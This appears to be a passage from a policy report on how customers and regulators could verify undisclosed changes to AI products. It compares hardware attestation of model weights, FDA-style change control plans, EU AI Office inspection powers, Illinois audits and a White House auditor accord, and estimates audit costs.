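Attestation is a cryptographic or hardware-backed statement of which software and model produced an answer. Cai and colleagues built a working version using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The main program runs on an ordinary processor and the model runs on a graphics chip, so both chips need this protection and the channel between them must be secure.

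When the machine starts, the hardware measures the core of the operating system by computing its fingerprint. One of the measured files contains a program that checks everything on the disk, including the software that runs the model. That software creates its own key, which lets the customer confirm that the connection ends inside the protected area. It also checks that the weights' fingerprint matches the one for the named model. The hardware signs a report of these measurements, and the customer compares them with published values.

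Cai and colleagues' method allows the weights to stay secret but requires the software that runs them to be open source, because customers can't learn anything from a fingerprint of unknown code. Anyone can compute the correct fingerprint of an open model's weights, but customers of a closed model such as Claude would learn only that the weights hadn't changed since the day before.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost on a model with eight billion weights running on one Nvidia H100 chip:

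| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |

The 3% matters most to a busy provider, which earns money by serving many customers at once. But the largest models run on many chips that exchange data, and a test on one chip can't measure the overhead of protecting those exchanges. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

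An attestation of weights would have passed every day while Claude Code got worse in March and April 2026, because the weights never changed. The effort level, system prompt and conversation history reach the model as input, so checking the software and weights doesn't detect a bad change to them. To cover them, the protected software would have to include the effort level and a fingerprint of the full input in each signed report. The customer would also need to know the correct effort level and fingerprint. A Claude Code user could compare the report with the request on their own computer, but a ChatGPT user would need a published prompt, or at least a published fingerprint.

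Attestation suits a company that hosts an open model, whose customers mainly worry about compressed or substituted weights. For a subscription product, a log and signed labels would cost less and cover more of what goes wrong.

### Declaring changes in advance, as medical device makers do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews plans for future changes to AI medical devices. Normally a maker has to go back to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that improves with new data, such as a program that finds signs of stroke on brain scans. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

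In a plan, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, the methods and pass marks it will use to test each one, and the benefits and risks of the changes. It can then release, without asking again, any change that falls within the plan and passes the tests. The maker doesn't release a change that fails, and it must make a new submission for a significant change outside the plan. The guidance also recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and updating its labeling as changes take effect.

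An AI company could publish a similar plan for its default settings. For example, the plan might let the company lower default effort by one level if tests on 870 shared tasks rule out a loss of more than three points, a 1% staged rollout finds no loss above that limit in any of five named kinds of session, and users get a notice with a button to keep the old level. Such a plan would have made Anthropic decide how large a loss was acceptable before it lowered Claude Code's default in March 2026, and customers could have seen the figure and objected to it. Auditors could also compare each change with a written rule, which is easier than judging whether someone should have flagged it.

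Other features of the FDA's system would suit AI products less well. The agency reviews the plan before the device goes on sale and can refuse it, while an AI company would set its own pass marks. A device that detects strokes has one purpose and an obvious measure of success, but people use a chatbot for almost anything, and a plan can't list tests for every use. A plan also covers only intended changes. If Anthropic had declared that it would prune old reasoning, the bug in that change would still have reached users. A company that makes 400 changes a year could not describe them all in advance, so plans would work best for a few recurring types, such as changes to effort, routing and compression.

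### The EU's power to inspect models

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal power to inspect AI companies. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, or any other information it needs to assess their compliance with the Act, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). Providers can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

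If that information is not enough or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and request access through the API or other technical means, including source code. The detailed procedure came into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that a draft of those rules also covered model weights and hosting infrastructure.

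With that much access, inspectors could answer questions that outside tests leave open, such as whether a provider had compressed its weights. But they can use it only to check compliance with a duty under the Act or to assess a systemic risk, and the duties concern models. The Office would have a reason to look if a provider compressed a model without updating its documentation. It would have no clear reason to look into a lower default in a coding tool, although it might notice the change while investigating something else.

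National consumer authorities have narrower technical powers but a better legal basis. The directive on digital services applies to product defaults. In cross-border cases, Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 lets the authorities that enforce it demand documents, inspect premises and make test purchases. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can compel documents and testimony in deception investigations. Both could ask for a full change record, but they usually act after complaints and would probably need to hire experts to rerun the evaluations.

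### Auditors in Illinois and under the White House accord

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 1, 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

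These terms would suit an audit of product changes, but the audit the law requires covers the developer's framework for managing catastrophic risks and the reports it publishes for new or "substantially modified" models. As in California, the developer's own framework explains when a modification is substantial. An auditor may therefore have to review a list of modifications to check whether the company followed its criteria, which is the closest the law comes to an audit of product changes. If the criteria concern only dangerous capabilities, the auditor will have nothing to report about a lower default setting.

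Another weakness, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), is that the developer makes the redactions and no provision gives the state an explicit right to see the full report. An audit of disclosure would need a stronger rule, at least for the number of changes found and the number announced, because a company could otherwise redact the omissions the audit was meant to find. It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist.

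Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor and a committee of independent directors. The controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.

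The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. But the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Inspector | Available | Checks | Reaches product defaults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Now | Duties of model providers, systemic risks | Not clearly |
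| Illinois auditors | From 2028 | Catastrophic-risk frameworks and model reports | Only if the developer's own criteria include them |
| White House accord auditors | Hired by the end of 2026 | Controls on dangerous capabilities and behavior | No |
| Consumer authorities | Now | Misleading conduct and, in the EU, changes to digital services | Yes, usually after complaints |

The accord's auditors could take on checking disclosures more easily than the others, because no legislature would have to act. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could add a requirement to log product changes. An auditor who already has access to deployment records for safety reasons could then check the log at little extra cost.

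### Cost, secrecy and slower fixes

In the invented audit, the auditor tested 66 changes and retested six. Each test runs 870 tasks on two versions, so at $1.24 a run, the total is about $155,000. Testing all 370 unflagged changes would cost about $800,000. Staff and new tasks for unusual parts of the product would cost extra. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford the sampled audit, since the computing would cost about 0.03% of its revenue. A small developer that can't afford this could keep the same log and have an auditor sample ten changes.

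Companies have good reason to keep a full change record private, since it would reveal their prompts, routing rules and failed experiments to rivals. The Illinois law offers a workable solution by letting developers limit copying and require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises. Customers need only the number of capability-affecting changes, how many the company announced, and the measured effect of the unannounced ones.

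Slower fixes would be a more serious drawback. Anthropic removed Claude Code's word limits four days after introducing them. If each prompt edit had required two weeks of outside review, the worse prompt would have stayed in place much longer. An audit after the fact avoids this delay because the company can release a fix immediately and log it the same day. Attestation could cause some delay, since customers' checks would fail after each change to the serving software until the company published the new measurements.

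The audit wouldn't slow anything down, but its findings would come late. Under an annual audit, subscribers might learn in early 2029 about a change that hurt their work in March 2028. By then most of them could do little about it, so the audit would help mainly by leading companies to announce changes they expect an auditor to find. Auditing a smaller sample every three months would cost about the same over a year and give developers a better chance of tracing bad code to the change that caused it while they still remember writing the code.
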